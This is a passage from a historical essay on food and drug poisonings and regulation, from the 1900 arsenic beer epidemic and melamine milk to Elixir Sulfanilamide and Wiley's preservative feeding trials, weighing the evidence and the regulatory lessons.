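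The finding that malt could also carry arsenic undercut the most popular remedy, a bill to reserve the name "malt beer" for beer brewed without sugar. Members of Parliament who spoke for farmers introduced the bill after the epidemic. They had long wanted to restrict substitutes for barley and hops, mainly to sell more English barley and hops. The Commons gave the bill a second reading by a majority of 112, but drinkers of "malt beer" would still have been at risk. Sir Michael Foster, a scientist in the Commons, also pointed out that no test of a finished beer could show whether its alcohol came from malt or sugar.

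The Commission cleared the brewing trade in general and did not recommend legal control of brewing ingredients. It wanted a central government officer with scientific training who could inspect, investigate how manufacturers made food, and advise local authorities. That seems to fit the problem better than a rule about malt, because the danger came from an impurity, not the choice of ingredient.

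The court cases were mainly commercial claims and prosecutions of small traders. Bostock went into liquidation and sued Nicholson. The Taranaki Daily News' *Impure Chemicals* (1904) reports that a judge awarded Bostock £7,000 but held that Nicholson was not liable for the brewers' claims. In Lancashire, prosecutors took 23 pubs to court under the 1875 Act for selling beer that was not of the quality the customer had asked for. The more serious charge of selling injurious food would probably have failed because the publicans could plead ignorance.

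Contamination caused the harm. Unlike Neal, the brewers used a lawful ingredient, though they too were saving money. They relied on a supplier who relied on another supplier.

### Melamine in Chinese infant milk, 2008

In China, dealers at milk-collecting stations watered the raw milk they sold to dairies, which gave them more to sell but lowered its protein content. To hide the loss of protein, they added melamine, a dangerous industrial chemical used in plastics and glues.

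The trick worked because the usual protein test, the Kjeldahl method, measures all the nitrogen in a sample, whether or not it comes from protein (*Voltamperometric Discrimination of Urea and Melamine Adulterated Skimmed Milk Powder*). To estimate protein, the laboratory multiplies the result by a fixed factor, which is 6.38 for milk because milk protein is about 16 per cent nitrogen. Melamine is 66.6 per cent nitrogen (*Occurrence of Melamine and Cyanuric Acid in Breast Milk*), so one gram of it registers as about 4.2 grams of protein.

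If a dealer adds a quarter of a litre of water to a litre of milk containing 32 grams of protein, the protein content falls to 25.6 grams per litre. Just under two grams of melamine would bring the protein reading back up to 32, and the dealer would have a quarter more milk to sell. Without the protein test, the dealer would have had no reason to add anything except water, though the diluted milk would still have been poor food for a baby.

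A dealer might also have thought melamine fairly safe. Gossner, Schlundt and colleagues (2009), in *The Melamine Incident*, put the single dose that kills half of a group of rats or mice at over 3 grams per kilogram of body weight. The body excretes melamine quickly and almost unchanged, but if enough of it collects in the urinary tract, it forms crystals, which grow into stones and can make the kidneys fail. Babies were especially exposed because many of them had formula every day for months. At the levels typical of the most contaminated brand, they swallowed about 40 to 120 times the daily intake that experts later judged tolerable. That limit was set 200 times below a dose that gave some rats bladder stones, so the babies' intake used up most of the safety margin.

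By December 2008 the Chinese health ministry had confirmed 294,000 cases and six deaths. *Portable SpectroChip-Based Immunoassay Platform for Rapid and Accurate Melamine Quantification in Urine* reports that 51,900 children went to hospital. The true number of cases was probably higher. When doctors screened 2,085 children, they found stones in 348, but only a quarter had symptoms.

The Sanlu Group, whose formula was the worst affected, received complaints from parents as early as December 2007. The first child died on 1 May 2008. Sanlu found melamine in its products in June but did not tell the local government until August, and the provincial government did not learn of it until 9 September. That day a newspaper reported that 14 babies in Gansu province had kidney stones. Investigators later found melamine in formula from 22 manufacturers.

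Sanlu may have begun as a victim of its suppliers, much as the English brewers did. But from June it knew what was in the milk and did not warn the public, and concern for its reputation may well have been a reason. Melamine in pet food had already caused kidney failure in animals in South Korea in 2004 and the United States in 2007.

This poisoning, which began as quality fraud, happened in a regulated market. China had food laws and inspectors in 2008, but large firms with good inspection records could win exemptions from routine government checks, and Sanlu had one. The government abolished these exemptions that September. A court later sentenced Sanlu's chairwoman to life in prison, and China executed two men for their part in making melamine powder and selling adulterated milk. These penalties were far heavier than any that followed Bradford or the beer epidemic, but they came after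 the children had been harmed.

Authorities outside China found almost no adulterated infant formula, even though 47 countries had received melamine-contaminated products of some kind. Gossner and colleagues suggest that import bans may have worked quickly, and note that many countries require approval or notification before anyone can sell infant formula. The near absence of adulterated formula is weak evidence that premarket approval works, because many of those countries may never have allowed Chinese formula in.

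### Poisonings that nobody recorded

These cases are good evidence of how adulteration injures people, including in ways that a survey would miss, because a sample could be harmless even when the practice behind it was unsafe. A chemist who tested Neal's lozenges a week earlier would have found gypsum and probably recorded them as adulterated but harmless. A brewer's glucose would have passed as a lawful ingredient.

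Like the modern fraud databases, these cases cannot show how often adulteration led to poisoning. We know about Neal's batch because it killed people, but nobody counted the harmless batches or the times a shop assistant opened the wrong cask and noticed in time. The record of the Bradford case would be the same whether one batch in 100,000 of the gypsum sweets British confectioners made in those decades went this badly wrong, which would make the practice rarely lethal, or one in 500, which would make it very dangerous.

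How well known a poisoning becomes also depends on the kind of poison. In Bradford, many people collapsed within hours of eating the same thing, and it took about a day to find out why. Arsenic in beer took nearly six months to identify, and doctors noticed the epidemic only because the number of cases jumped. Arsenic from malt had caused no such jump, so it had contaminated beer for years without anyone recording a poisoning. Infant deaths from bad milk, such as New York's swill milk, were also hard to notice because many babies died of diarrhoea anyway. By contrast, the paralysis that adulterated Jamaica ginger caused in 1930 was unusual enough to attract attention.

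The deaths in famous cases are therefore a minimum. Bradford and the beer epidemic together killed perhaps 160 people, in a country where around half a million died each year. The malt evidence suggests that adulteration and contamination had a larger effect on mortality than those deaths alone would indicate, but it can't be used to estimate how much larger.

Population statistics can reveal harm that case records miss. *Arsenic and Fertility* (2026) compared changes in birth rates in areas affected by the beer epidemic with changes elsewhere. It found that the poisoning cut births by 10 per cent in 1901, and that the rate recovered after about 28 weeks. The timing fits best with fewer conceptions or more early miscarriages. Few of the couples could have known that beer was involved, and a doctor counting cases of neuritis would not have counted them.

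## Deaths from medicines sold without safety tests

Medicines injured Americans in several ways before 1938. Makers of patent medicines sold potent drugs without naming them or knowing much about their risks. A city laboratory in St. Louis allowed tetanus toxin to contaminate an antitoxin. Two Boston bootleggers added an industrial chemical to Jamaica ginger to cheat a government test. Massengill dissolved a useful drug in a poisonous solvent it had not checked. Only the Jamaica ginger case was the kind of fraud that the food chemists were looking for.

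### Patent medicines and headache powders

Patent medicines were branded remedies that people bought without a prescription. Until 1906, no federal law required their labels to name any ingredients. The tonic Peruna was about a quarter alcohol. Mrs. Winslow's Soothing Syrup, which mothers gave to teething babies, contained morphine, and a mother who did not know this had no reason to be careful about giving a second spoonful.

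Nobody counted the babies who died from these morphine syrups. Too much morphine makes a baby drowsy and slows its breathing, and a doctor who arrived when the baby was dying could easily blame the illness the mother had bought the syrup to treat.

There are better numbers for headache powders, many of which contained acetanilide, a coal-tar drug that doctors began to use against fever in the 1880s. It also reduces the blood's ability to carry oxygen, so patients who take too much turn blue and may collapse. *The harmful effects of acetanilid, antipyrin, and phenacetin* (Kebler, Morgan and Rupp, 1909) was the best attempt to count the injuries. Lyman Kebler had left the drug firm Smith Kline and French to direct the government's Drug Laboratory, according to the FDA's *Promoting Safe & Effective Drugs for 100 Years*.

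The government chemists put questions to 925 physicians about acetanilide and two similar painkillers, antipyrin and phenacetin. They also went through the cases in medical journals from 1884 to 1907. A British summary, *The Harmful Effects of Acetanilide, Antipyrin, and Phenacetin* (1909), gives both counts:

| Drug | Poisonings, physicians | Deaths, physicians | Habitual users, physicians | Poisonings, journals | Deaths, journals |
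|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acetanilide | 614 | 16 | 112 | 297 | 13 |
| Antipyrin | 105 | 5 | 7 | 488 | 10 |
| Phenacetin | 95 | 7 | 17 | 70 | 3 |
| Total | 814 | 28 | 136 | 855 | 26 |

Nearly half of the poisoned patients had taken acetanilide without a prescription. The rest had presumably got it from a doctor, so secret formulas cannot explain all of the harm. Doctors were learning from experience, and by 1909 about 87 per cent of those who used it gave no more than 5 grains (about a third of a gram) at a time. But doses not much larger had often poisoned adults, and as little as 2 grains had poisoned children.

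This is good evidence that the drugs killed people, but it doesn't reliably show how many. Doctors who had lost a patient had more reason to answer. The summary gives 925 both as the number of doctors asked and as the number who replied, which would mean that every doctor replied, an unlikely result. Two doctors could have reported the same patient, and some cases may appear in both counts. Nobody knew how many doses people had taken.

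The two counts also differ on which drug caused the most poisonings. Acetanilide accounts for 75 per cent of the cases doctors reported, and antipyrin for 57 per cent of those in the journals. In the survey, 7 of the 95 phenacetin poisonings were fatal, a higher share than for acetanilide, although doctors thought phenacetin the mildest of the three drugs. The higher share may be due to chance, or doctors may have forgotten the milder phenacetin cases.

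Twenty-eight deaths among the patients of 925 doctors is one death for every 33 doctors. The United States had roughly 130,000 doctors at the time, so if Kebler's were typical, the three drugs had killed about 3,900 people in some 25 years, or around 160 a year. This estimate could be several times too high if he wrote to doctors with a special interest in the subject, and it leaves out people who died without seeing a doctor. Still, these painkillers quite possibly killed more Americans than Massengill did, though they never caused a national scandal.

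Makers often added caffeine to headache powders, supposedly to protect the heart. People had been taking the mixture for years by the time Hale tested combinations like it on animals in a government laboratory. *The Influence of Certain Drugs upon the Toxicity of Acetanilide and Antipyrine* (Hale, 1909) reported that caffeine made acetanilide more toxic.

The headache powders had not been tested for safety, and secrecy about their ingredients made them more dangerous. The 1906 law required labels to declare acetanilide, but it did not require manufacturers to run Hale's experiment.

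### Tetanus in antitoxin and vaccine, 1901

Technicians made diphtheria antitoxin by injecting a horse with small doses of diphtheria toxin, waiting for antitoxin to build up in its blood, then bleeding it and bottling the serum. Parascandola reports in *The Public Health Service and the Control of Biologics* that the treatment cut the diphtheria death rate in Paris hospitals from 52 to 25 per cent.

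The St. Louis health department made its own diphtheria antitoxin and gave it free to any doctor who asked. A November 1901 newspaper article, reprinted in US Deadly Events' *Tetanus tainted (horse blood) diphtheria antitoxin, St Louis, MO*, reported a death rate of a little over 8 per cent among patients who received it, compared with 35 per cent before the programme began.

On 30 September 1901 the department bled a retired milk-wagon horse called Jim. He showed signs of tetanus the next day, and his handlers killed him the day after that. The city bacteriologist, Amand Ravold, should have made sure nobody used the serum from that bleeding. Some of it went out anyway, labeled with the date of an earlier, safe bleeding (Richter and Emrich, 2021, *Hero Horses in the Fight Against Disease*). Thirteen children died of tetanus.

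A test on guinea pigs would probably have exposed the bad serum. According to the newspaper article, Ravold had tried his product on at least a dozen. But his assistant, Martin Schmidt, who had kept quiet out of friendship, told the inquest at the end of November that Ravold had not tested the serum before releasing it. The janitor, Henry Taylor, eventually testified that he had given out the September serum because the August supply had run out and he thought it was safe. He changed his story only after a long session with the chief of detectives, so his account may not be reliable. The city dismissed Ravold and Taylor, and nobody faced criminal charges.

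The serum was contaminated, and no company was involved. The department made no profit from it and had only a part-time bacteriologist, a janitor to help him and very little money. That shortage of staff and money was enough to cause the kind of carelessness that people usually blame on greed.

Some doctors concluded that businesses would do better than boards of health. In a talk reported in *New York Medical Jurisprudence Society* (1902), W. R. Inge Dalton argued that boards of health should leave the work to manufacturers, who had millions invested in their plants and would take every precaution out of self-interest.

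Nine children in Camden, New Jersey, died of tetanus after smallpox vaccination in the autumn of 1901. Much of the country's vaccine then came from private "vaccine farms". *Early smallpox vaccine manufacturing in the United States* (Esparza, Lederman and colleagues, 2020) describes these as small businesses, usually with a stable and an operating room. Their owners relied on testimonials from users, and advertised their bacterial counts if the results were good. Many of the people vaccinated could not refuse. The historian Michael Willrich, quoted by KWBU (2011), points out that governments compelled vaccination without making any effort to check that the vaccines were safe.

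It is not certain that the vaccine caused the Camden deaths. Esparza and colleagues attribute them to contamination, as does Junod's *Biologics Centennial* (2002). But *Progress in Fevers* (1902) reports a review of 52 cases of tetanus after vaccination, in which repeated tests found no tetanus germs in the suspected vaccine and many patients had badly neglected their wounds. *Tetanus from Anti-Variolar Vaccination* (1915) reports that John Anderson of the Public Health Service was also sceptical. He vaccinated monkeys and guinea pigs with vaccine he had deliberately contaminated, and none developed tetanus.

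Anderson also found eight cases of tetanus among 585,000 army and navy vaccinations, or about one in 73,000. Camden had about 76,000 people, so at the military rate it would have had about one case even if doctors had vaccinated everybody. Soldiers probably kept their wounds cleaner than children who lived near stables, which may explain part of the difference, but a bad batch still seems the more likely cause.

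The larger firms worried about their reputations. Within weeks, Parke, Davis & Co.'s *Parke, Davis & Company's Vaccine Virus* (1902) stated in a medical journal that none of the people who died in Camden and five other places had received its vaccine. But good firms could still lose customers through somebody else's mistake. In Chicago, for example, diphtheria deaths rose by a third in November 1901 because parents refused antitoxin. This risk helps explain why commercial manufacturers wanted federal licences, which would also shut out careless rivals and discourage cities from competing with them.

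The Act that the U.S. Congress passed in July 1902 let federal officers inspect a licensed establishment at any reasonable hour. Every package had to carry the maker's name, address and licence number, and an expiry date. Offenders faced a fine of up to $500, a year in prison or both. The Act licensed establishments, and officials developed the testing of individual batches afterwards, although *History of Federal Regulation*, an account by critics of the FDA, describes the system as premarket approval for every biological drug.

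The law would probably not have covered the serum that killed the children in St. Louis, because it applied only to sales in the District of Columbia and trade across state or national borders. St. Louis had given its serum away locally. Licensing did not end contamination either. In 1955 Cutter Laboratories, a licensed manufacturer, sold polio vaccine that contained live virus. According to Parascandola, it caused 71 cases of paralytic polio and 11 deaths.

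### Jamaica ginger, 1930

Jamaica ginger extract was an old stomach remedy made mostly of alcohol. During Prohibition, the national ban on alcoholic drinks from 1920 to 1933, many people bought it to get drunk. The government allowed druggists to sell it as a medicine if it contained enough ginger to make it almost too bitter to drink. Inspectors checked this by boiling off the liquid and weighing the remaining solids.

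A bootlegger who wanted a drinkable product therefore had to replace most of the ginger with something that had little taste, mixed with alcohol and did not boil away with it. Castor oil worked for a while. In early 1930, Harry Gross and Max Reisman of Boston switched to tri-ortho-cresyl phosphate, an oily chemical used in lacquers and plastics. Gross reportedly asked the supplier whether it was toxic and accepted the answer that it was not.

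A week or more after drinking the extract, people began to lose the use of their feet and sometimes their hands. Some recovered, but others walked with a high, slapping step for the rest of their lives. Nobody kept a national register, and estimates of the number paralysed start at around 30,000. Gross and Reisman pleaded guilty and received fines and suspended prison sentences.

The injuries came from quality fraud that used an untested additive. As with melamine in Chinese milk, the additive was chosen to pass a particular test. Inspectors judged how much ginger was in the bottle by weighing the residue, and the chemical added weight. Without the test, Gross and Reisman could have sold alcohol with a little ginger in it, which would have made their customers drunk without crippling them. This is a reason to choose tests that are hard to cheat, such as one for the pungent compounds in ginger.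 It is a weaker reason to have no tests, since sellers had been cheating on untested goods for centuries.

It is less clear that a safety test would have saved anyone. Chickens readily develop this kind of paralysis, but rats hardly show it, so a careful chemist who tested the additive only on rats might have judged it safe.

### Elixir Sulfanilamide, 1937

Sulfanilamide could cure streptococcal infections that had often been fatal. Merck, Squibb, Eli Lilly and other companies sold sulfanilamide drugs, mostly as tablets and capsules (Akst, 2013, *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937*). In June 1937 a salesman for Massengill reported that customers in the South wanted a liquid version. The firm's chief chemist, Harold Watkins, found that the drug would dissolve in diethylene glycol, a chemical used in antifreeze. The finished product was 72 per cent diethylene glycol, 16 per cent water and 10 per cent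 sulfanilamide, with raspberry extract, saccharin and caramel for flavour.

The company's laboratory checked how the mixture looked, tasted and smelled, but nobody tested it for toxicity, and no law required them to. Ballentine's *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (1981) points out that a few simple animal tests would have shown the danger. Watkins could also have found evidence in medical journals that diethylene glycol could damage the kidneys. The label named only the sulfanilamide, as EBSCO's *Elixir sulfanilamide scandal* notes, so even a doctor who knew of the solvent's risks would not have known the mixture contained it.

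Massengill began shipping the elixir on 4 September, sending out 633 commercial lots and 671 samples for doctors. Patients took it for complaints ranging from sore throats to gonorrhoea. The victims' kidneys failed, and they were ill for one to three weeks, in severe pain, with no known treatment. Akst counts 105 deaths, of 71 adults and 34 children. Some accounts give 107 deaths and describe most of the victims as children, which is hard to reconcile with Akst's breakdown. More than 300 people went to hospital, according to AIHP's *Sulfanilamide and the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act*.

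#### The warning and the recall

On 11 October, the American Medical Association, whose drug council many doctors consulted, heard of deaths in Tulsa, Oklahoma. It telegraphed the company for the formula. Appalachian History (2019) reports that Samuel Massengill, the owner, supplied it but asked the association to keep it strictly confidential, and suggested that patients might have mixed the elixir with other drugs. Five weeks after the launch, Watkins took small amounts himself to show confidence in the product and felt no ill effects. Even before the launch, one man taking a small dose would have been a very poor safety test.

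The association's chemists identified the solvent, confirmed in animal tests that it was lethal, and issued warnings through newspapers and radio. The FDA learned of the deaths on 14 October, from a New York doctor. ACSH, an American advocacy group, complains that the FDA has since taken most of the credit for the response. The complaint seems fair with regard to finding the cause.

Getting the bottles back was harder. By the time FDA inspectors reached the company's headquarters, it had telegraphed more than 1,000 salesmen, druggists and doctors asking them to return the product, but had not told them that it could kill. The company sent a stronger message only when the FDA insisted. The agency then assigned nearly all of its 239 inspectors and chemists to the search.

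Some of the people inspectors questioned did not want to help. A salesman in Texas would not say where his stock had gone until the state authorities jailed him. A doctor in South Carolina told an inspector that he had given the elixir to five patients and that none had died. The inspector asked around and found that four had died, including a mill worker whose family had left the bottle on his grave. Inspectors also had to work from poor records, such as a prescription made out to "Mrs. Jackson (no address)". *Lessons Learned from 1937* (Corby, 2021) describes one Texas inspector who drove 460 miles and visited 45 druggists within 24 hours.

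Ballentine reports that the searchers recovered 234 gallons and one pint of the 240 gallons of elixir shipped, so patients had drunk a little under six gallons. If the recovered elixir had killed people at the same rate, about 4,300 would have died. That is probably how others estimated that the recall saved as many as 4,000 lives. The true number must be lower, because many doctors would have stopped prescribing the elixir once they heard the warnings.

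#### Why the word "elixir" mattered

The FDA could not seize a medicine merely because it was poisonous. But "elixir" implied a solution in alcohol, and Massengill's elixir contained no alcohol, so the agency could treat it as misbranded. It made 25 seizures on that ground. If Massengill had called the product a "solution", the FDA would have had no case against it.

Samuel Massengill expressed regret for the deaths but said, "I do not feel that there was any responsibility on our part." He was right in a narrow sense, since the firm had made the product as it intended and the law required little more. Watkins killed himself. The company later pleaded guilty to misbranding and paid a fine of about $26,000, or roughly $250 for each person who died.

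Victims could also sue. *History of Federal Regulation* rightly objects that the usual story leaves this out, and notes that plaintiffs won damages from Massengill for gross negligence, so the fine was not the firm's only penalty. But the firm had been liable for its mistakes all along, and that had not led anyone there to test the solvent on animals in the summer of 1937. Watkins apparently suspected no danger, and the threat of a lawsuit works best on a company that does.

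#### The safety review in the 1938 law

A bill to replace the 1906 law had been before Congress since 1933. The deaths helped get it passed, and Congress added a section on new drugs to prevent more like them. A manufacturer now had to send the FDA an application that gave the drug's composition, the results of safety tests, and the methods of manufacture and quality control. If the FDA did not act within sixty days, the manufacturer could sell the drug.

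This was a mild form of premarket approval, since a drug could go on sale unless the FDA objected in time. But it addressed the failure directly, because Massengill would have had to report safety tests on the elixir and had none.

*Path dependency and the rescuing of the biomedical research enterprise*, a recent critique, argues that Congress adopted animal testing hastily and that animals predict human reactions poorly. The Jamaica ginger case gives some support to the second claim, but the elixir case does not, because the animals given the solvent died of it.

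A safety review of the formula also cannot stop a supplier from delivering the wrong ingredient. *Global and national actions to prevent trade in substandard and adulterated medicines* describes cough syrups linked to the deaths of more than 300 children in The Gambia, Uzbekistan and Indonesia in 2022. The syrups contained diethylene glycol and the related ethylene glycol. Unlike the elixir, which was sold untested, these syrups were contaminated. Preventing contamination requires testing ingredients and finished batches even after the formula has been approved.

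### Whether Massengill was an exception

A defender of the drug industry could reply that Massengill was one careless firm, and that it would be unfair to judge the rest of the industry by Watkins's mistake. Several companies sold sulfanilamide in 1937, but only Massengill poisoned its customers on this scale. Some larger manufacturers had research laboratories and tested new drugs on animals, though no law required it.

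Other sulfanilamide makers had a better record, but they mostly sold tablets and capsules, which need no liquid solvent, so their record does not show that they would have tested one. Massengill also had a good reputation before the deaths. A. S. Calhoun, a Mississippi doctor who lost six patients to the elixir, had thought of it as a "great and reputable" company.

Among other new drugs, dinitrophenol had killed and blinded people, and cinchophen had caused fatal liver damage. Walter Campbell, the head of the FDA, cited both while campaigning for a stronger law, so he naturally chose bad cases. Even so, together with the headache powders, these cases suggest that companies fairly often sold drugs before learning of their dangers.

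Even if nearly every firm was careful, one careless firm was enough to kill 105 people, because patients and doctors could not tell an untested medicine from a tested one. If 200 firms each launched two new medicines a year and tested 99 per cent of them, four untested medicines would still reach the market every year. If one in twenty untested medicines was seriously poisonous, there would be a disaster about every five years. A voluntary scheme may not cover those four medicines. Massengill, for example, had never submitted the elixir to the American Medical Association's council.

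A legal requirement to test medicines adds less expense for careful firms than for careless ones, since careful firms already do the tests, but it can also delay useful drugs. Sulfanilamide saved so many lives that holding back the drug itself for a year would very likely have killed more people than the elixir did. A sixty-day review kept the harm from delay fairly small. The case for review weakens as the delay grows, unless the extra time uncovers dangers that a short review would miss.

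## Feeding experiments with chemical preservatives

Chemical preservatives were harder to judge than red lead or watered milk because they were useful. Borax, salicylic acid, formaldehyde and sodium benzoate kept food from spoiling, and spoiled food could make people ill. But they could also help a manufacturer sell stale food as fresh, and nobody knew how much a person could safely eat. From 1902 the US government tried to find out by feeding them to volunteers. Two groups of government scientists came to opposite conclusions about benzoate, and some manufacturers stopped using it despite the disagreement.

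### Fresh food or hidden spoilage

A chemical that protected customers by preserving food could also deceive them about its age. American Heritage notes that borax kept butter from spoiling but could also make old butter seem fresh. Harvey Wiley, the head of the Bureau of Chemistry, thought formaldehyde in milk was especially bad because it prevented the souring that would have shown buyers the milk was old, while many disease germs kept growing (Wiley (1908), in *Influence of Preservatives and Other Substances Added to Foods upon Health*).

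Defenders of benzoate replied that it had almost no colour, smell or taste and so could not disguise anything. The National Association for the Promotion of Public Health's *Food Preservation* (1909), a pro-benzoate pamphlet, describes a demonstration in an Indiana court case. A manufacturer's chemist took tomato pulp made from half-rotten factory refuse and divided it into three portions. The untreated pulp and the pulp with benzoate stayed brown and foul, but vinegar and spice oils turned the third portion bright red and appetising. This is a fair point about the finished ketchup, but the government inspector Bitting reported in *Experiments on the Spoilage of Tomato Ketchup* (1909) that makers of cheap ketchup stored pulp from cannery waste in barrels until they had enough to ship. A preservative helped them keep the refuse usable until they could add the spices.

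Earlier research on safety was limited. Tunnicliffe and Rosenheim, in *On the Influence of Boric Acid and Borax upon the General Metabolism*, found no agreement on whether borax in food was harmful. The Yale chemist Russell Chittenden had given animals up to 5 grams of borax a day without affecting their nutrition. The only published metabolic experiment on a human had covered one man for a few days. Tunnicliffe and Rosenheim experimented on three children. The youngest, aged two and a half, gained 300 grams during a week on boric acid, after losing 160 grams in the previous eight days, but weight changes in one child over about two weeks are very weak evidence of safety or harm.

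### How the Poison Squad trials worked

Wiley was already campaigning for a federal food law when Congress authorised his experiments in 1902. He recruited twelve healthy young men, mostly employees of the Department of Agriculture, and fed them in the Bureau's basement. They enlisted for a year at a time, and about 60 took part over five years. A newspaper reporter named them the Poison Squad. *The History of a Crime Against the Food Law* (Wiley, 1929) reprints his testimony to Congress about the method. Each man promised to eat and drink only what the Bureau gave him, and to hand over all his urine and faeces. He also signed a release in case the experiment injured him. Wiley learned of only three men who broke their pledges.

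A trial usually began with about ten days of plain food. The staff weighed each man and his meals and adjusted the ration until his weight held steady. He then had to eat that ration every day while taking the preservative. This stage lasted from 20 to 60 days, and the staff stopped the doses if he became clearly ill. He then ate plain food for about another ten days so the staff could see whether he recovered.

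The chemists compared what each man ate with what he excreted. An adult whose weight is steady excretes about as much nitrogen as he eats, so if a man ate 15 grams a day and began to excrete 16, he was probably breaking down protein faster than he replaced it. The chemists did similar calculations for phosphorus, sulphur, fat and energy, and examined the men's urine and, in some trials, their blood under a microscope. They could not check the organs for damage because, as Wiley told Congress, he could not kill the men to examine their kidneys.

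These were his main findings:

| Substance | What Wiley reported |
|---|---|
| Borax and boric acid | Poor appetite, headaches, stomach discomfort; at 4 or 5 grams a day most men could not work |
| Salicylic acid | Better appetite at first, then discomfort and gradual weight loss; less harmful than its reputation |
| Sulphurous acid and sulphites | Illness, and fewer red and white blood cells |
| Benzoic acid and sodium benzoate | Nausea, headache, weight loss, a few cases of vomiting |
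| Formaldehyde | Irritation and disturbed metabolism, with almost no weight loss |
| Copper sulphate | Severe stomach pains, nausea, sometimes vomiting |
| Saltpetre | Slight disturbances only |

Wiley wanted all of these kept out of food, though he admitted that his data did not justify a sweeping condemnation of saltpetre. In the sulphite trial, which was among the harshest, four of the twelve men were too ill to take the last five days' doses (Wiley, Bigelow and Weber, 1907, *Influence of Food Preservatives and Artificial Colors on Digestion and Health*). Half the men in the borax trial dropped out because of ill health, according to Gizmodo's *These Men Ate Poison So You Could Have the FDA*.

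The larger borax doses were far above what most people ate, but Wiley also tested half a gram a day, which someone could get from 100 grams of meat and butter containing 0.5 per cent borax. The men felt nothing for the first two or three weeks. Then their appetites began to fail, and most developed persistent headaches. Wiley decided that half a gram was too much to eat regularly, though a healthy man could take it for a limited time without much danger. But *The Effect of Preservatives on Metabolism* (Wiley, 1905) reported that borax had hardly changed the men's nitrogen balance. They excreted markedly more phosphoric acid, but it isn't clear that this hurt anyone. The case against borax at ordinary doses therefore rested largely on how the men said they felt.

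### Weaknesses in the design

Wiley's experiments had no control group eating the same measured ration without a preservative. In the first year, six men rested while the other six took borax, but the resting men ate freely and nobody analysed their excreta. Wiley compared each man's results during dosing with his results beforehand, so any other change could look like an effect of the preservative. He conceded that influenza might explain some of the illness among men taking 1 or 2 grams of borax a day.

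The regime itself could also have spoiled the men's appetites. A congressman named Kennedy told Wiley about a man who had bet that he could eat a quail a day for thirty days. He won but made himself sick, although there was nothing wrong with the quail. Wiley answered that borax, unlike quail, was a drug. This missed the point that anyone forced to keep eating the same amount may come to dread eating. A much better answer would have been to give six men the same ration with harmless capsules.

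The volunteers also knew they were taking something. Wiley did not tell them what or how much, but newspapers often printed the details. When the men found borax in the butter, they stopped wanting butter, so he switched to capsules. His best reply to the charge that the men imagined their symptoms was the salicylic acid trial. A mostly new group of men should have dreaded that drug as much as borax, yet most felt better at first and ate more. This is some evidence that the borax symptoms were not all imaginary. But salicylic acid relieves pain, and that real benefit could have outweighed an imagined harm.

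Wiley tended to read every result as evidence of harm. If a symptom went away after the doses stopped, he took that as more proof that the preservative had caused it. When some men's appetites stayed poor into the autumn, he took that as proof of lasting injury. Salicylic acid seemed to speed up the breakdown of tissue and formaldehyde seemed to slow it down, and he counted both as damage. With so many measurements on twelve men, some would have changed by chance.

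He acknowledged part of this, writing that the Bureau settled doubtful questions in the consumer's favour because manufacturers could challenge its decisions in court and consumers could not. That is a defensible rule for deciding what to allow in food, but it makes his reports a poor guide to how dangerous the preservatives were.

The trials may have exaggerated the immediate effects, but they could also have missed more serious ones. Healthy young men were probably less sensitive than infants or invalids, as Wiley often pointed out, and a few weeks of doses could not reveal cancer or gradual kidney damage.

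Wiley also argued that no dose of a harmful preservative could be safe. He drew a curve of injury running from a lethal dose down to zero, and said it proved mathematically that even a tiny dose did a tiny injury. But he had assumed this conclusion by drawing the curve so that injury reached zero only when the dose did. The body can completely dispose of some chemicals if the dose is small enough. It turns benzoic acid into hippuric acid, for example, and people excrete all of a dose of up to 10 grams, according to the chemical safety database IPCS INCHEM. Wiley's practical argument was stronger. If a manufacturer could keep food sound without a preservative, customers had no reason to take even a small risk.

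### The Remsen Board and benzoate

In January 1908 President Theodore Roosevelt asked Ira Remsen, president of Johns Hopkins University, to lead a board of five scientists to settle questions on which leading experts seriously disagreed. Chittenden, Herter and Long (1909), in *Influence of sodium benzoate on nutrition and health of man*, reported separate trials at three universities, which lasted about three months.

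The board found that less than half a gram of sodium benzoate a day was harmless. Doses of up to 4 grams did not injure general health, though they caused slight physiological changes whose significance the board did not know. Ketchup usually contained no more than 0.1 per cent benzoate, so a person would have to eat half a kilogram of it to get half a gram. In March 1909 the government allowed benzoate in food, provided the label stated the amount.

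Some of the disagreement was about interpretation, since Wiley would probably have called those slight changes injuries. But his men had also felt sick. The physiologist E. E. Smith, whom the pamphlet quotes, said that eleven of the twelve had been unwell both before and during the benzoate trial, and that the twelfth had no symptoms. If Smith was right, the trial was worth very little. However, he was arguing for benzoate, and Wiley said that a surgeon had examined the volunteers and found them healthy.

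A smaller experiment controlled better for suggestion. Lucas, in *Some effects of sodium benzoate*, gave twelve men plain cider and twelve men cider with 0.1 per cent benzoate, and told all of them to expect plain cider. The benzoate group reported headaches, nausea and vomiting, and some had albumin in their urine. Lucas did not say how many men had each symptom, so the result is hard to weigh. He had taken 6 grams of benzoate a day in milk for three days without discomfort. His results suggested that acid in the cider released benzoic acid, which was more irritating. If so, a trial with food that was less acidic could miss an effect in cider or ketchup. But men with free access to plain cider drank about 1.2 litres in an evening, and few people eat that much ketchup.

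Wiley said that the Secretary of Agriculture, James Wilson, refused to publish his reports on copper sulphate and saltpetre because manufacturers protested. The benzoate report came out only because an official misunderstood an order to hold it back. Once the board existed, the Bureau had to stop its own feeding trials. Manufacturers also opposed his work in the newspapers. Wiley told Congress that one persistent critic of the borax trial, H. H. Langdon, was working for the borax company.

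Remsen wrote in Scientific American's *The United States Referee Board* in 1911 that two presidents and Wilson had left the board entirely free, and that its members had worked for much less than their usual pay. He may well have been right about the experiments, but Wilson chose the questions and decided what to do with the answers, so manufacturers could have influenced policy through him without anyone tampering with a result. The board later agreed with Wiley that copper sulphate should stay out of food, which suggests it did not simply approve whatever manufacturers wanted. But Wiley complained that its decision came three years after his, and that canners had kept using copper in the meantime.

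### How regulators judge these substances today

Wiley's recommendations have held up better than his experiments. US rules do not allow manufacturers to preserve food with borax, salicylic acid or formaldehyde. The European Union permits borax only in caviar. High doses of boron compounds damage fertility in animals, and formaldehyde causes cancer in people who inhale enough of it. This evidence does not confirm that half a gram of borax caused the headaches Wiley's volunteers had.

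The board was closer to the modern view of benzoate. American manufacturers may still use up to 0.1 per cent. A common safety limit is 5 milligrams a day per kilogram of body weight, or 350 milligrams for a 70-kilogram adult, which is a little stricter than the board's half gram. Neither set of trials could have revealed that benzoate can react with vitamin C in some soft drinks to form traces of benzene, which causes cancer.

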